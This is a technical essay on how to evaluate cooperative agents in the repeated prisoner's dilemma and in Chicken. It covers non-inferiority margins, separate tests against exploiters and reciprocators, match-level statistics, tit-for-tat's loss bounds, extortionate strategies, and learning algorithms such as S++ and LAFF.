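The margin must be positive but no larger than the reference's advantage. Against TFT, a cooperative reference has an advantage, so the evaluator can choose any positive margin below 16 points. Against ALLD, both advantages are negative, so no valid margin exists. Choosing another reference would not help, because defecting in every round is the best response to ALLD and no strategy can earn more than 10.

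The margin against TFT should be far below 16 points. Preserving half the benefit, as the FDA required of reteplase, would mean a margin of 8. An agent that cooperates with TFT for four rounds and then defects for the other six earns 12 + 5 + 5 = 22 points, so it keeps half of ALLC's advantage over ALLD. Few people would say that it cooperates nearly as well as ALLC. The EMA says more generally that a large benefit over a placebo doesn't make it acceptable to lose a large part of that benefit.

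### A two-part test

If no cooperative reference works against ALLD, the evaluator needs a different standard for that kind of co-player. The natural choice is the security value, the 1 point per round that any player can guarantee itself by defecting. The floor becomes ALLC, because with defectors the evaluator wants to detect submission. Over ten rounds against ALLD, ALLC earns 0 points and the security value is 10. That 10-point advantage over the floor leaves plenty of room for a margin.

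This suggests two separate tests, both of which an agent has to pass:

- The exploiter test: against co-players that take advantage of cooperation, the agent's average payoff must stay within a margin of the security value.
- The reciprocator test: with co-players that return cooperation, its average payoff must stay within a margin of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

If matches last ten rounds and each test allows a margin of 2 points per match, an agent must score more than 8 points per match against ALLD and more than 28 against TFT.

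| Agent | Against ALLD (must exceed 8) | With TFT (must exceed 28) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 9 | 30 | Passes both |
| ALLC | 0 | 30 | Fails the exploiter test |
| ALLD | 10 | 14 | Fails the reciprocator test |

Grim trigger gets the same scores as TFT, so it passes too.

Each cooperative move against ALLD loses an agent 1 point, so a margin of 2 points requires it to cooperate with ALLD fewer than two times per match on average. TFT does so once, in the first round. With a margin of 1 point, TFT would fail, and so would any other agent that opens with cooperation, even though an agent needs that opening to sustain cooperation with grim trigger. The loss from that first move is 0.1 points per round over ten rounds but 0.01 over a hundred, so an evaluator who sets the margin per round can use a stricter one in longer matches.

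In the reciprocator test, one early defection against TFT uses up only half of the 2-point margin, but an agent that defects in the first round against grim trigger loses at least 16 points. Making this mistake in one match out of eight uses up the whole margin, even if the agent plays as well as possible afterwards. The test again assumes a match with no announced end, because otherwise an agent could cooperate with TFT for eight rounds, defect in the remaining two and still finish with 30 points.

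If the evaluator instead averages the results over the whole panel, the average can hide either kind of failure. On a panel with nine TFT players and one ALLD player, the combined standard is (9 × 30 + 10)/10 = 28 points per match. ALLC averages 27, which is within the 2-point margin, even though it scores nothing against the defector. On a panel with nine ALLD players and one TFT player, the combined standard is 12, and ALLD passes with 10.4. In general, ALLC passes the pooled test whenever fewer than a fifth of the co-players are ALLD, and ALLD passes whenever fewer than an eighth are TFT.

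High scores from trusting partners can also make up for failures with other partners. ALLD scored 74 on the panel with one ALLC, one TFT and one ALLD player. If the evaluator expects 30 points from each cooperative partner and 10 from the defector, the standard is 70, so ALLD beats it. Unconditional cooperators therefore belong in a separate test of restraint, not in either of these two tests.

The two-part test can miss mild exploitation because the security value is a low standard. A submissive agent whose partner defects in every fourth round still averages 2.25 points per round, so it passes the exploiter test. The test only detects exploitation that leaves the agent worse off than if it had defected throughout. Evaluators who want to detect milder forms need a higher payoff standard for play against exploiters.

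Evaluators also need to decide before the test which co-players count as exploiters and which as reciprocators. This is easy for ALLD and TFT but harder for a learning agent or a language model that reciprocates for a while and then stops. An evaluator who classifies such co-players after seeing the scores could assign them to whichever test the agent can pass.

### What it costs to require both

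An evaluator who requires an agent to pass both tests doesn't have to correct for multiple testing. If an agent falls short against exploiters by at least the margin, it can pass overall only by passing the exploiter test by chance, which happens at most 2.5 per cent of the time, however well it does with reciprocators. Ganzfried did apply a correction when he combined two tests, because a chance rejection in either would have made a random player look non-random. An evaluator also needs to correct if they intend to claim success when an agent passes only one test.

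Requiring an agent to pass both tests makes good agents more likely to fail. If an agent good enough to pass has an 80 per cent chance of passing each test, and the two sets of matches are independent, it has only a 64 per cent chance of passing both. Raising that chance to 80 per cent requires each test to have a power of about 89 per cent, which takes roughly 31 per cent more matches.

The number of matches needed depends largely on how close the agent's true score is to the limit. Suppose scores vary from match to match with a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure) and the margin is 2. An agent whose true average equals the standard needs about 49 matches for an 80 per cent chance of passing one test. An agent with a true shortfall of 1 point, like TFT's against ALLD, needs about 196. For the same chance of passing two equally hard tests, it needs about 258 in each. These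 figures assume a fixed standard, such as the security value, that the evaluator knows exactly. If the evaluator has to estimate the reference's score from equally variable matches, the agent and the reference each need about twice as many.

Requiring an agent to pass separately against every co-player is even more demanding. With ten co-players and a 90 per cent chance of passing against each, a good agent would pass all ten only 35 per cent of the time. A more practical approach is to apply the formal test to each group and publish the score against every individual co-player, so that readers can see whether one of them exploited the agent much more successfully than the rest.

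### Counting matches, not rounds

All these calculations assume independent observations, and rounds of the same match aren't independent. If an agent defects once against grim trigger, every later round changes. Statisticians measure this with the intra-match correlation, which is the share of the variation in round payoffs that comes from differences between matches. With m rounds per match and a correlation of ρ (rho),

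effective observations = total rounds / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose an evaluator records 4,000 rounds in 40 matches of 100 rounds each, with a within-match correlation of 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 4,000 rounds contain about as much information as 130 independent ones. Ignoring the correlation makes the standard error about 5.5 times too small. In the earlier example, the true standard error of 0.05 would appear as 0.009, the lower bound would move from −0.178 to −0.098, and the agent would wrongly pass the 0.1 margin.

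Longer matches barely help, because at this correlation 40 matches can never provide more than 133 effective observations, even if each lasts for thousands of rounds. Splitting the same 4,000 rounds into 400 matches of ten raises the number to about 1,080 if the correlation stays the same. The simplest safe method is to average the payoffs within each match and treat each average as a single observation. Ye and colleagues do this in their experiments with language models, treating each of the 30 runs per condition as one data point.

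The same problem arises with co-players. Forty matches against four exploiters mostly show how the agent does against those four. If the evaluator wants to make a claim about exploiters in general, and results against the same co-player have a correlation of 0.2, the 40 matches give only about as much information as 14 independent ones. Adding new co-players then helps more than adding rematches. If both players are programs that never randomise, a rematch always gives the same result, so one match per pairing is enough, and the only uncertainty left is whether the panel of co-players is representative.

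These corrections, the power calculations and the two-part test all come from general trial statistics, not from studies of repeated games. The correlations are also invented, so an evaluator would have to estimate the real ones from trial matches.

### Perfect scores

Agents in these tests often cooperate in every match or in none, and the usual formula for the standard error fails in both cases. For a proportion p from n matches, the formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is 0 or 1. If an agent plays 40 matches with a reciprocator and never defects first, its estimated rate of clean matches is 100 per cent with a standard error of zero, so it would pass the test whatever the margin.

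An agent that defects first in one match out of twenty has about a 13 per cent chance of getting through 40 matches without defecting first. The exact lower limit for an agent with a perfect record is the true rate of not defecting first that would produce such a record in 2.5 per cent of tests. For n matches, that rate is 0.025 to the power 1/n, which is 91.2 per cent for 40 matches. A perfect record therefore meets a margin of five percentage points only if it covers at least 72 matches.

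Payoffs have the same problem, because the standard deviation is zero if every match ends at 30 points. The evaluator can use the exact bound to calculate how large the average loss might be. After 40 clean matches, up to 8.8 per cent of future matches could still go wrong. If each of those ended at 14 points, the score of a constant defector, the average loss across all matches would be about 1.4 points. This is within the 2-point margin, so the agent passes the reciprocator test even on this pessimistic assumption. After only 20 clean matches, the same calculation gives a possible loss of about 2.7 points, so the agent does not pass.

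### When each agent becomes the next reference

Developers often compare a new version with the previous one. If every version only has to be non-inferior to the last, small losses can add up, a problem that medical researchers call biocreep. With a margin of 2 points per match against TFT, each of eight successive versions could score slightly less than 2 points below the one before it and still pass, provided the developers ran enough matches. The last version could then score about the same as ALLD, having lost nearly all of the 16 points that separate mutual cooperation from constant defection.

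The two-part test avoids this as long as evaluators keep its original standards. The security value and the payoff from mutual cooperation come from the payoff table, so they don't change when a new agent appears. But the panel might change if developers also use each new version as one of the reciprocating co-players, because the co-players would then gradually become less cooperative along with the agents. Evaluators can detect such a change by including ALLC, ALLD and TFT in every round of testing, since these three should score the same if the panel is unchanged.

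## Which strategies limit their losses against any opponent?

A non-inferiority test estimates an average over the opponents that the evaluator chose. However many matches it includes, an opponent outside that set might do far more damage. For some simple strategies, including TFT, mathematicians can prove a limit on losses that holds against every opponent, even one that knows the strategy and plans far ahead. The limit may cover only one of two kinds of loss. A player can earn less than its co-player or less than it could have guaranteed itself, and a limit on one doesn't always limit the other.

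### Falling behind the co-player

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, study how far an opponent can get ahead of a TFT player. They call TFT "essentially unbeatable" in a game if the opponent's total lead never exceeds the largest payoff difference possible in a single round, whatever the opponent does and whichever action TFT starts with. In the prisoner's dilemma, this difference is T − S, or 5 points with the usual payoffs, so the opponent's lead never exceeds 5 points, however long the match.

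The proof for games with two actions is short. In a symmetric game, two players who choose the same action earn the same, so the lead changes only when they choose differently. TFT falls behind only when it cooperates while its opponent defects. It then defects until the opponent cooperates again, when TFT gets 5 and the opponent gets 0. So the opponent must lose its 5-point lead before it can gain another 5 points.

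If TFT opens with cooperation, the opponent's final lead depends only on the opponent's last move. An opponent that defects in the last round finishes 5 points ahead, as ALLD does when it beats TFT by 14 to 9. An opponent that cooperates in the last round finishes level. In the earlier example, the player who defected only in round 3 and TFT both ended on 29 points.

Games with more than two actions must meet a further condition. Duersch and colleagues prove that TFT is essentially unbeatable in a symmetric two-player game if and only if it is an exact potential game. In such a game, a single function of both players' actions, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever only that player switches action. For the prisoner's dilemma, the potential can be 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if only one defects and 3 if both do. Switching to defection then raises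 the potential by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector, which equals the player's gain in payoff.

In symmetric two-player games, an equivalent condition is easier to use. There must be a fixed number f for each action, such that a player who chooses x against y earns f(x) − f(y) more than the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, f is 5 for defection and 0 for cooperation. Suppose TFT opens with y₁ and its opponent plays x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. TFT plays x₁ in round 2, x₂ in round 3, and so on, so the opponent's total lead is

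[f(x₁) − f(y₁)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + … + [f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)] = f(xₙ) − f(y₁).

Everything in between cancels, leaving the payoff difference of a single round. The condition holds in many games that economists study, including simple models of two firms competing or two people contributing to a public good.

Tit-for-tat (TFT) can fall behind without limit in a game that Duersch and colleagues construct with three actions, A, B and C. A player who chooses A against B earns 1 point more than the other player, C against A also earns 1 point more, and C against B earns 10 more. These margins can't be written as differences between fixed numbers assigned to the actions, because the first two imply that C should beat B by 2. An opponent can exploit this by playing A, B and C in a repeating cycle. Because TFT copies the opponent's previous action, the opponent loses by 1 point in two rounds out of three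 and wins by 10 in the third, so the opponent's lead grows by 8 points per cycle.

TFT loses this game because it copies every move, including bad ones. A player who copies the opponent only after earning less would switch to C and stay there. Duersch and colleagues note that this rule is essentially unbeatable in the same game. Evaluators who replace the prisoner's dilemma with a richer game, such as dividing several items, therefore shouldn't assume that copying the opponent still protects a player.

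### Falling below the security value

The 5-point limit compares two scores, so it doesn't show how large either of them is. To find out how little TFT itself can earn, compare each round with the security value of 1 point:

- Cooperating with a defector loses TFT 1 point.
- Mutual defection neither gains nor loses anything.
- Mutual cooperation gains 2 points.
- Defecting against a cooperator gains 4 points.

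As shown earlier, between any two rounds in which TFT cooperates and its opponent defects, there is a round in which TFT defects and its opponent cooperates. Each loss of 1 point after the first therefore follows a gain of 4. TFT's total never falls more than P − S = 1 point below the security value, so it earns at least n − 1 points over n rounds. It earns exactly n − 1 only against an opponent that defects in every round.

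A weaker bound applies to any strategy that never falls more than 5 points behind its opponent. The two players together earn at least 2 points in every round, so they earn at least 2n over n rounds. A player who trails by at most 5 therefore has at least n − 2.5 points.

Both limits on TFT's own payoff require T + S to be at least 2P. This condition fails in the earlier game with T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0. If an opponent in that game alternates between defecting and cooperating, TFT copies each move one round later and so alternates between earning 0 and 5. After 100 rounds it has 250 points, although always defecting would have secured 300. TFT still doesn't lose to its opponent, which also has 250. Grim trigger is safer in this game. It cooperates in at most one round in which its opponent defects, so it never ends more than 3 points below the security value.

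A player can also protect its own payoff and still fall further behind its opponent. In the arrangement from the discussion of the folk theorem, one player always cooperates while the other defects in every fourth round. If the cooperator switches to permanent defection as soon as its partner defects more often, it too can never end more than 1 point below the security value. But as long as the arrangement lasts, it falls another 5 points behind every four rounds.

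ALLD meets both standards perfectly, since it never falls behind its opponent and never earns less than the security value. Duersch and colleagues prove that a class of strategies including ALLD and grim trigger is essentially unbeatable. An evaluator who knows only that an agent is essentially unbeatable can conclude that it isn't submissive, but can't rule out that it always defects.

### Partners and rivals

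The partners and rivals of Hilbe and colleagues separate these cases. The exact definitions use average payoffs per round in an endless match and apply to games where T + S is less than 2R, which is true here (5 against 6). A strategy is a partner if it meets two conditions:

- If the co-player uses the same strategy, both players average R.
- If the co-player uses a different strategy, it averages at most R, and it can average R only if the first player does too.

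A strategy is a rival if a player using it always gets an average payoff at least as high as the co-player's. Both definitions cover every possible co-player, including those with unlimited memory.

ALLC is neither a partner nor a rival. It fails the second condition for a partner because ALLD averages 5 against it. ALLD is a rival but not a partner, since two ALLD players average 1 each. TFT is both a partner and a rival if the match is endless and later rounds count as much as early ones, because an opponent's 5-point lead then makes no difference to the average.

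If matches end, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival. A partner must never be the first to defect, or two copies of it would not fully cooperate. A rival must never be the first to cooperate, because ALLD would then finish ahead. TFT cooperates first, so in any real test it is a partner at best. Essential unbeatability is a more practical standard than rivalry for such tests, because it lets a player open with cooperation and limits how much the player can lose by doing so.

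With the usual payoffs, TFT is then a partner only if the continuation probability δ is above 2/3, whereas grim trigger needs only 0.5. TFT needs a higher δ because co-players can alternate between defecting and cooperating. They average 5/(1 + δ) against TFT, which exceeds the mutual cooperation payoff of 3 if δ is below 2/3. Grim trigger prevents this because it never cooperates again after a defection.

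Partners don't necessarily limit their own losses. Generous TFT plays like TFT but forgives a defection with some probability q. By Hilbe and colleagues' formula, it is a partner in an endless match if q is below 1/3. With q = 0.3, its expected total over ten rounds against ALLD is 6.3 points, while ALLD's is 24.8. It would therefore fail the exploiter test, which requires more than 8. After 100 rounds, it is about 31 points below its security value, and the shortfall keeps growing. ALLD still averages less than the 3 points per round it could have had from mutual cooperation, which is all that the definition of a partner requires.

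### Extortion

Some rivals are more subtle than ALLD. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the co-player does. They called strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies. Some are extortionate, meaning that the player always takes the larger share of anything the two earn above the payoff for mutual defection.

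Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, give an example for the usual payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.8. The extortioner defects in the first round. After that, its probability of cooperating depends on what happened in the previous round:

| Extortioner's last move | Co-player's last move | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperated | 1 |
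| Cooperated | Defected | 1/8 |
| Defected | Cooperated | 3/4 |
| Defected | Defected | 0 |

With these probabilities, the extortioner's average always exceeds 1 by twice as much as the co-player's does. If the co-player always defects, both average 1. If it always cooperates, the extortioner averages 3.5 and the co-player 2.25, the same division as in the folk theorem example. The co-player can't average more than 2.25, so if it cares only about its own points, it will cooperate in every round.

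Extortioners never lose to anyone, but they do badly when they meet each other. Both defect in every round, so each averages 1. An extortioner also averages 1 against TFT in an endless match, because TFT keeps the two averages equal while the extortioner keeps its own surplus twice as large as its opponent's, which is possible only if neither has a surplus. An extortioner would therefore pass the exploiter test and fail the reciprocator test, just as ALLD does.

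Experiments with people gave similar results. In one study that Hilbe and colleagues describe, participants played against computer programs without knowing what kind of opponent they faced. The extortionate program outscored every person it played, but a generous program earned more points on average because people cooperated with it more. An evaluator who counted only wins would therefore have preferred the extortionate program, even though it earned less. Fairness seems to explain why people cooperated more with the generous program, since participants who knew they were playing against a program cooperated equally with both kinds.

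### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

The limits given so far hold only if TFT carries out every move as intended. Each time it cooperates by accident with a constant defector, the defector's lead grows by 5 points and TFT falls 1 more point below its security value. If TFT makes this mistake about once every 100 rounds, its total loss grows slowly but has no fixed limit.

Mistakes do more harm when two TFT players meet. They move between three patterns of play:

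- In mutual cooperation, they average 3 points each. One mistake makes them take turns defecting.
- When they take turns, they average 2.5. The next mistake leads to mutual cooperation or mutual defection with equal probability, depending on who makes it.
- In mutual defection, they average 1. One mistake makes them take turns again.

In the long run, the players spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, half taking turns and a quarter in mutual defection. All four combinations of moves are then equally common, and each player averages

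(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

This is no better than if both players chose every move by tossing a coin. The long-run average is the same whether players make a mistake once in a hundred moves or once in a million, but the decline takes longer when mistakes are rarer. With one mistake per hundred moves, about 82 per cent of ten-round matches between TFT players contain no mistakes, so an evaluator who runs only short matches will hardly notice the problem.

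More forgiving strategies recover from mistakes, but defectors can exploit them. Win-stay, lose-shift, for example, repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 5 points and changes it if it earned 0 or 1. When one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. But against ALLD, the strategy cooperates every second round and loses 30 to 5 over ten rounds.

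### Friendly rivals

To be a partner despite mistakes, a strategy has to forgive accidental defections. To be a rival as well, it has to punish deliberate ones, but it can't tell the two apart. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched for strategies that are both partners and rivals, which they call friendly rivals. They assumed an endless match without discounting and mistakes so rare that their direct effect on the average payoff disappears.

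None of the 16 deterministic strategies that use only the last round is a friendly rival. Of the 65,536 that use the last two rounds, 7,639 sustain cooperation with a copy of themselves despite mistakes and 2,144 never lose in the long run, but only eight do both and are therefore friendly rivals. Of those that use the last three rounds, about 7 trillion are friendly rivals, which is fewer than one in two million.

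Murase and Baek single out a strategy with three rounds of memory that they call CAPRI, after its five rules:

- Cooperate after three rounds of mutual cooperation.
- Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
- Punish a defection once, then cooperate again if the co-player accepts it.
- Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
- In all other cases, defect.

Suppose one of two CAPRI players defects by accident. In the next round, the other defects while the first cooperates, and then both return to cooperation. Each has earned 5 points in one of these two rounds and 0 in the other, so they are level again. Two TFT players would keep taking turns defecting. CAPRI players avoid this because they remember that the second defection was a punishment.

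CAPRI's response doesn't depend on whether the first defection was deliberate. A co-player that defects on purpose and then accepts punishment gets 5 points over two rounds, instead of the 6 it could have had by cooperating. If it keeps defecting, CAPRI defects too.

The table compares these strategies over ten rounds against ALLD without mistakes, and in a very long match against a copy of themselves with rare mistakes. CAPRI starts as if both players had just cooperated for three rounds.

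| Strategy | Own total against ALLD | ALLD's total | Long-run average with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 0 | 50 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 30 | 3 |
| Generous TFT (q = 0.3) | 6.3 | 24.8 | 3 |
| TFT | 9 | 14 | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| CAPRI | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| ALLD | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Only CAPRI combines a small loss to ALLD with full cooperation after mistakes, but it exploits unconditional cooperators (ALLC) after defecting by accident. Murase and Baek wanted a strategy that earns more than ALLC when the two meet, to keep ALLC from spreading by drift. If CAPRI defects by accident and its co-player doesn't punish it, CAPRI cooperates once more and then, by its fifth rule, defects for as long as the co-player keeps cooperating. A test of restraint without mistakes wouldn't detect this, because CAPRI and ALLC would cooperate throughout.

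It is less clear how much friendly rivals matter in evolving populations. In the 2020 simulations, CAPRI became the most common strategy under a wide range of conditions, but the researchers had made it one in every hundred new mutants, and its competitors remembered only the co-player's last move. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, instead drew new strategies at random from all those with up to three rounds of memory. Friendly rivals then played only a minor role in populations where everyone meets everyone, because being either a partner or a rival was usually good enough.

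These strategies became dominant when the population consisted of groups whose members played only each other but sometimes copied strategies from other groups. A strategy then had to do as well as its rivals within the group, and the group had to cooperate well enough for outsiders to copy it. A panel that contains both exploiters and reciprocators puts similar pressure on an agent.

### Stable cooperation in other games

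Researchers who study reciprocity have mostly asked whether cooperation is stable, which is a different question from whether cooperators can limit their losses. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) covers populations whose members meet in random pairs and may react to how a co-player treated them (direct reciprocity), to how that co-player treated others (indirect reciprocity), or to a mixture of the two. It proves that full cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium in every two-player social dilemma with two actions, if players are likely enough to meet again and seldom misjudge what others did.

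Their result covers the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, and the hawk-dove game, where each player would rather give way than have both fight. Earlier models that combined the two kinds of reciprocity covered only the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which R + P = T + S. The usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs don't meet this condition, since R + P is 4 and T + S is 5. Where R + P and T + S differ, Hübner and colleagues find that strategies based only on a co-player's last action can't support cooperation if they use any indirect reciprocity and players sometimes misperceive each other. Players also need to consider what the co-player's partner did in the same round.

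With the usual payoffs and only direct reciprocity, the probability that a pair meets again must be at least 0.5, the same threshold as for grim trigger. In a population of 50 that relies entirely on reputation and makes no errors, the formula gives a threshold of only 0.02, because a defector also faces consequences from everyone else.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the proof relies on equalizer strategies, which fix the co-player's average payoff at R whatever the co-player does. Cooperation is stable because the co-player can't gain by defecting, but the co-player doesn't lose anything by defecting either. Hübner and colleagues use "partner" for any strategy that is never the first to defect and forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. This definition is weaker than the earlier one because a co-player may now average R while the player earns less.

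To give ALLD an average of 3 points per round, an equalizer has to cooperate in half of all rounds, so that ALLD gets 5 points in those rounds and 1 point in the others. The equalizer gets 0 and 1 respectively, an average of 0.5. After 100 rounds, it would be about 50 points below its security value and 250 behind ALLD, even though it is part of a cooperative equilibrium.

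## Which reference points can replace the unconditional cooperator?

A strategy can be part of a cooperative equilibrium and still lose heavily to a defector, so stability alone is not enough to judge an agent's results. The main candidates to replace ALLC's score as a payoff standard are the security value, the best-response value, a fair bargaining payoff, and the score of a fixed conditional strategy such as TFT. The table shows what each would require over ten rounds with no announced end. The last column is for the game of Chicken, where the candidates disagree in a different way.

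| Reference | Against ALLD | With TFT | With ALLC | Chicken, against a player who always dares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security value | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Best-response value | 10 | 30 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Fair (egalitarian) payoff | 30 | 30 | 30 | 6.25 |
| TFT's score | 9 | 30 | 30 | 0.25 |

### The game of Chicken

In the usual story, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must choose whether to yield or dare. Daring pays if the other driver yields, but if both dare, they crash. DiGiovanni and Tewari use these payoffs in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (row player first):

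| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 / 1 |
| Row dares | 1 / 0.25 | 0 / 0 |

If the other player dares, yielding earns 0.25 and daring earns nothing. Yielding is therefore the best reply to daring, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the best reply to defection is to defect. The players do best together by taking turns, so that one dares while the other yields. Each then averages (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, more than the 0.5 each would get if both always yielded.

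Suppose the co-player has committed itself to daring in every round. After ten rounds, the totals are:

| Agent | Own total | Co-player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 2.5 | 10 |
| Takes turns whatever the co-player does | 1.25 | 5 |
| TFT, opening by yielding | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always dares | 0 | 0 |

The agent that always yields earns the most, but it gives the co-player the best possible result. The agent that insists on taking turns earns half as much and limits the co-player to 5 points, less than the 6.25 the co-player would get by taking turns too. A co-player that foresees this has no reason to commit to daring.

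### Security value

The security value rewards an agent for protecting itself. It works well against exploiters in the prisoner's dilemma because the safe move, defection, also denies them their gain. It works less well in Chicken, where the safe move is to yield, which is what an aggressive player wants.

The exploiter test described earlier would therefore give the wrong answer in Chicken. An agent that always yields earns 2.5 points and meets the standard exactly. An agent that insists on taking turns falls 1.25 points short, even though only the second agent makes aggression unprofitable. Before using the security value in a new game, an evaluator should check whether an agent can secure it without rewarding the exploiter.

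### Best-response value

The best-response value rewards an agent for adapting to its co-player. Against the committed player in Chicken, it is 0.25 per round, the same as the security value, so an agent can reach it while giving in to a bully. An agent can also reach it by giving in to the extortionate strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, since the best response to that strategy is to accept the smaller share.

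The standard misleads here because it takes the co-player's strategy as given. A co-player who knows that the agent will always play a best response will choose to bully it. Against ALLC the standard has the opposite fault, since it requires the agent to defect throughout and take 50 points.

An agent may also be unable to reach this reference point. This happens when the agent can't tell grim trigger from ALLC, and *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves a similar result for partners that keep learning. For any number of actions from three up, there is a game where, whatever strategy the agent uses, some adaptive partner keeps the agent's payoff below that of the best strategy on a fixed list.

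### A fair bargaining payoff

A player's gain is its average payoff minus its security value. The egalitarian bargaining solution is the pair of average payoffs that makes the smaller of the two players' gains as large as possible, among the pairs that the players could produce together and that give each at least its security value. In the prisoner's dilemma, the solution is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 points, a gain of 2. In Chicken, it is taking turns, which gives each player 0.625, a gain of 0.375.

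Comparing agents' payoffs with the egalitarian payoff rewards agents for reaching good bargains and detects mild exploitation that the security value misses. For example, a submissive agent whose partner defects in every fourth round falls 0.75 points per round short of the egalitarian payoff.

Against ALLD, however, every agent falls at least 20 points short of the standard over ten rounds, no matter how it plays. The egalitarian payoff is more useful against ALLD as a limit on what the co-player earns. ALLD gets 14 points against TFT, well below the limit of 30, but 50 against ALLC.

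The solution also depends on the units. Suppose the evaluator doubles all of one player's points, perhaps because they are worth twice as much money. That player faces the same trade-offs as before, but mutual cooperation now gives it a gain of 4 and its partner a gain of 2. To equalise the gains at 2.5 each, the "fair" solution now requires the first player to cooperate in every round while its partner defects in every fourth, which is the same arrangement that served as an example of exploitation.

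### The score of a conditional strategy

An evaluator can also run tit-for-tat against the same co-players and use tit-for-tat's scores as the standard. This rewards reciprocity without requiring the agent to exploit unconditional cooperators, and the target is always attainable because tit-for-tat has attained it. The standard works well in short prisoner's dilemma matches without mistakes.

TFT hardly works as a reference point in Chicken. Against a player who always dares, it yields once and then dares for the rest of the match, so it ends with 0.25 points, a tenth of its security value and a score almost any agent could match. Two TFT players who both open by yielding keep yielding instead of taking turns, and they average 0.5 each. If one opens by daring, they swap moves every round and average 0.625. The same alternation lowers their scores in the prisoner's dilemma.

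*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) tested this on a larger scale, comparing 25 algorithms on 144 types of two-player, two-action game. It used six measures of success and matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. A generalised version of TFT had an average rank of 15.3. Strategies like it succeeded in prisoner's dilemmas but not consistently in other games, and generalised TFT did worse in longer matches because it didn't adapt to its partner.

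### One standard for each type of co-player

Since every single standard fails against some co-player, researchers have tried using different standards for different kinds. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose three requirements for a learning algorithm:

- **Targeted optimality:** against a class of opponents chosen in advance, its average payoff comes close to the best-response value.
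- **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, it earns close to what some efficient equilibrium would give it, meaning an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
- **Safety:** against anyone else, it earns close to its security value or more.

The algorithm has to meet these requirements with high probability after a reasonable learning period, not only in the limit of an infinitely long match.

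How strict the three requirements are depends on the chosen class of opponents. If the class contains only stationary opponents, ALLD meets all three in the prisoner's dilemma. It even meets the compatibility requirement, because two ALLD players get the payoffs of the single-round game's only equilibrium. Counting equilibria of the repeated game makes this requirement only slightly stricter, because some efficient ones give one player barely more than 1 point per round.

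In a follow-up paper, Powers and Shoham extend the class to opponents that react to the last few rounds. ALLD then fails, because TFT belongs to the class and the best response to it averages 3. But the extension doesn't help against a bully. In the Chicken example, the best-response value against a committed player, the security value, and the payoff from the least favourable efficient equilibrium are all 0.25, so an agent that always yields to such a player breaks none of the three requirements.

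Powers and Shoham saw this in their tests. Their algorithm begins by trying to bully. It switches to a best response if its opponent appears stationary, and falls back on the safe strategy if its average payoff drops too low. Across a large collection of games, it earned more than the other algorithms against every opponent except a copy of itself. A purely bullying strategy did better against that copy, because the algorithm always gave in and surrendered the better outcome in games like Chicken. When two bullies played each other, they finished near the bottom.

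### An algorithm that learns to accept less

The most successful algorithm in the comparison by Crandall and colleagues has the same weakness. S++ came first or second on all six measures at all three match lengths. It holds a collection of sub-strategies, which the researchers call experts, and an aspiration level, which is the average payoff it currently considers achievable. It repeats these steps:

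1. Calculate the highest payoff that each expert could achieve.
2. Discard experts whose potential is below the aspiration level.
3. Choose one of the rest and follow it for several rounds.
4. Move the aspiration level towards the average payoff from those rounds.

When two copies of S++ play Chicken, each first tries to bully the other. Both get poor payoffs, so they stop and settle on fair cooperation. Against a player that never stops bullying, the same process leads S++ to submit. Suppose its aspiration starts at 0.625 and falls by 10% (an invented rate) after each attempt that earns nothing. After nine attempts, it is about 0.24, which experts that accept 0.25 per round can meet.

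An evaluator who looks only at payoffs would call this a success, because S++ has found the best response. In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall had proposed judging such algorithms by a measure called disappointment. Minimising disappointment is equivalent to maximising payoffs, though he notes that no algorithm can guarantee to eliminate it in general. An agent that earns as much as possible from each opponent can still give its opponents a reason to become bullies.

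### How LAFF decides what to aim for

DiGiovanni and Tewari designed an algorithm called LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly) to adapt to its co-players without rewarding bullies. They measure its regret, here simply its shortfall from a benchmark, and choose a different benchmark for each type of co-player:

| Type of co-player | Benchmark | Value in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory: follows a fixed rule based on recent rounds | Best-response value | Depends on the rule |
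| Follower that insists on a fair share | Egalitarian payoff | 0.625 |
| Follower that accepts any enforceable deal | Bully value | 1 |
| Adversarial: may do anything | Security value | 0.25 |

A follower is a co-player that learns a best response once the agent settles on a consistent rule, as standard learning algorithms do. The bully value is the most the agent can get from a follower with no standard of fairness. Regret against followers is difficult to measure because their moves depend on the agent's. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a general definition of regret that lets every player respond to the history of play.

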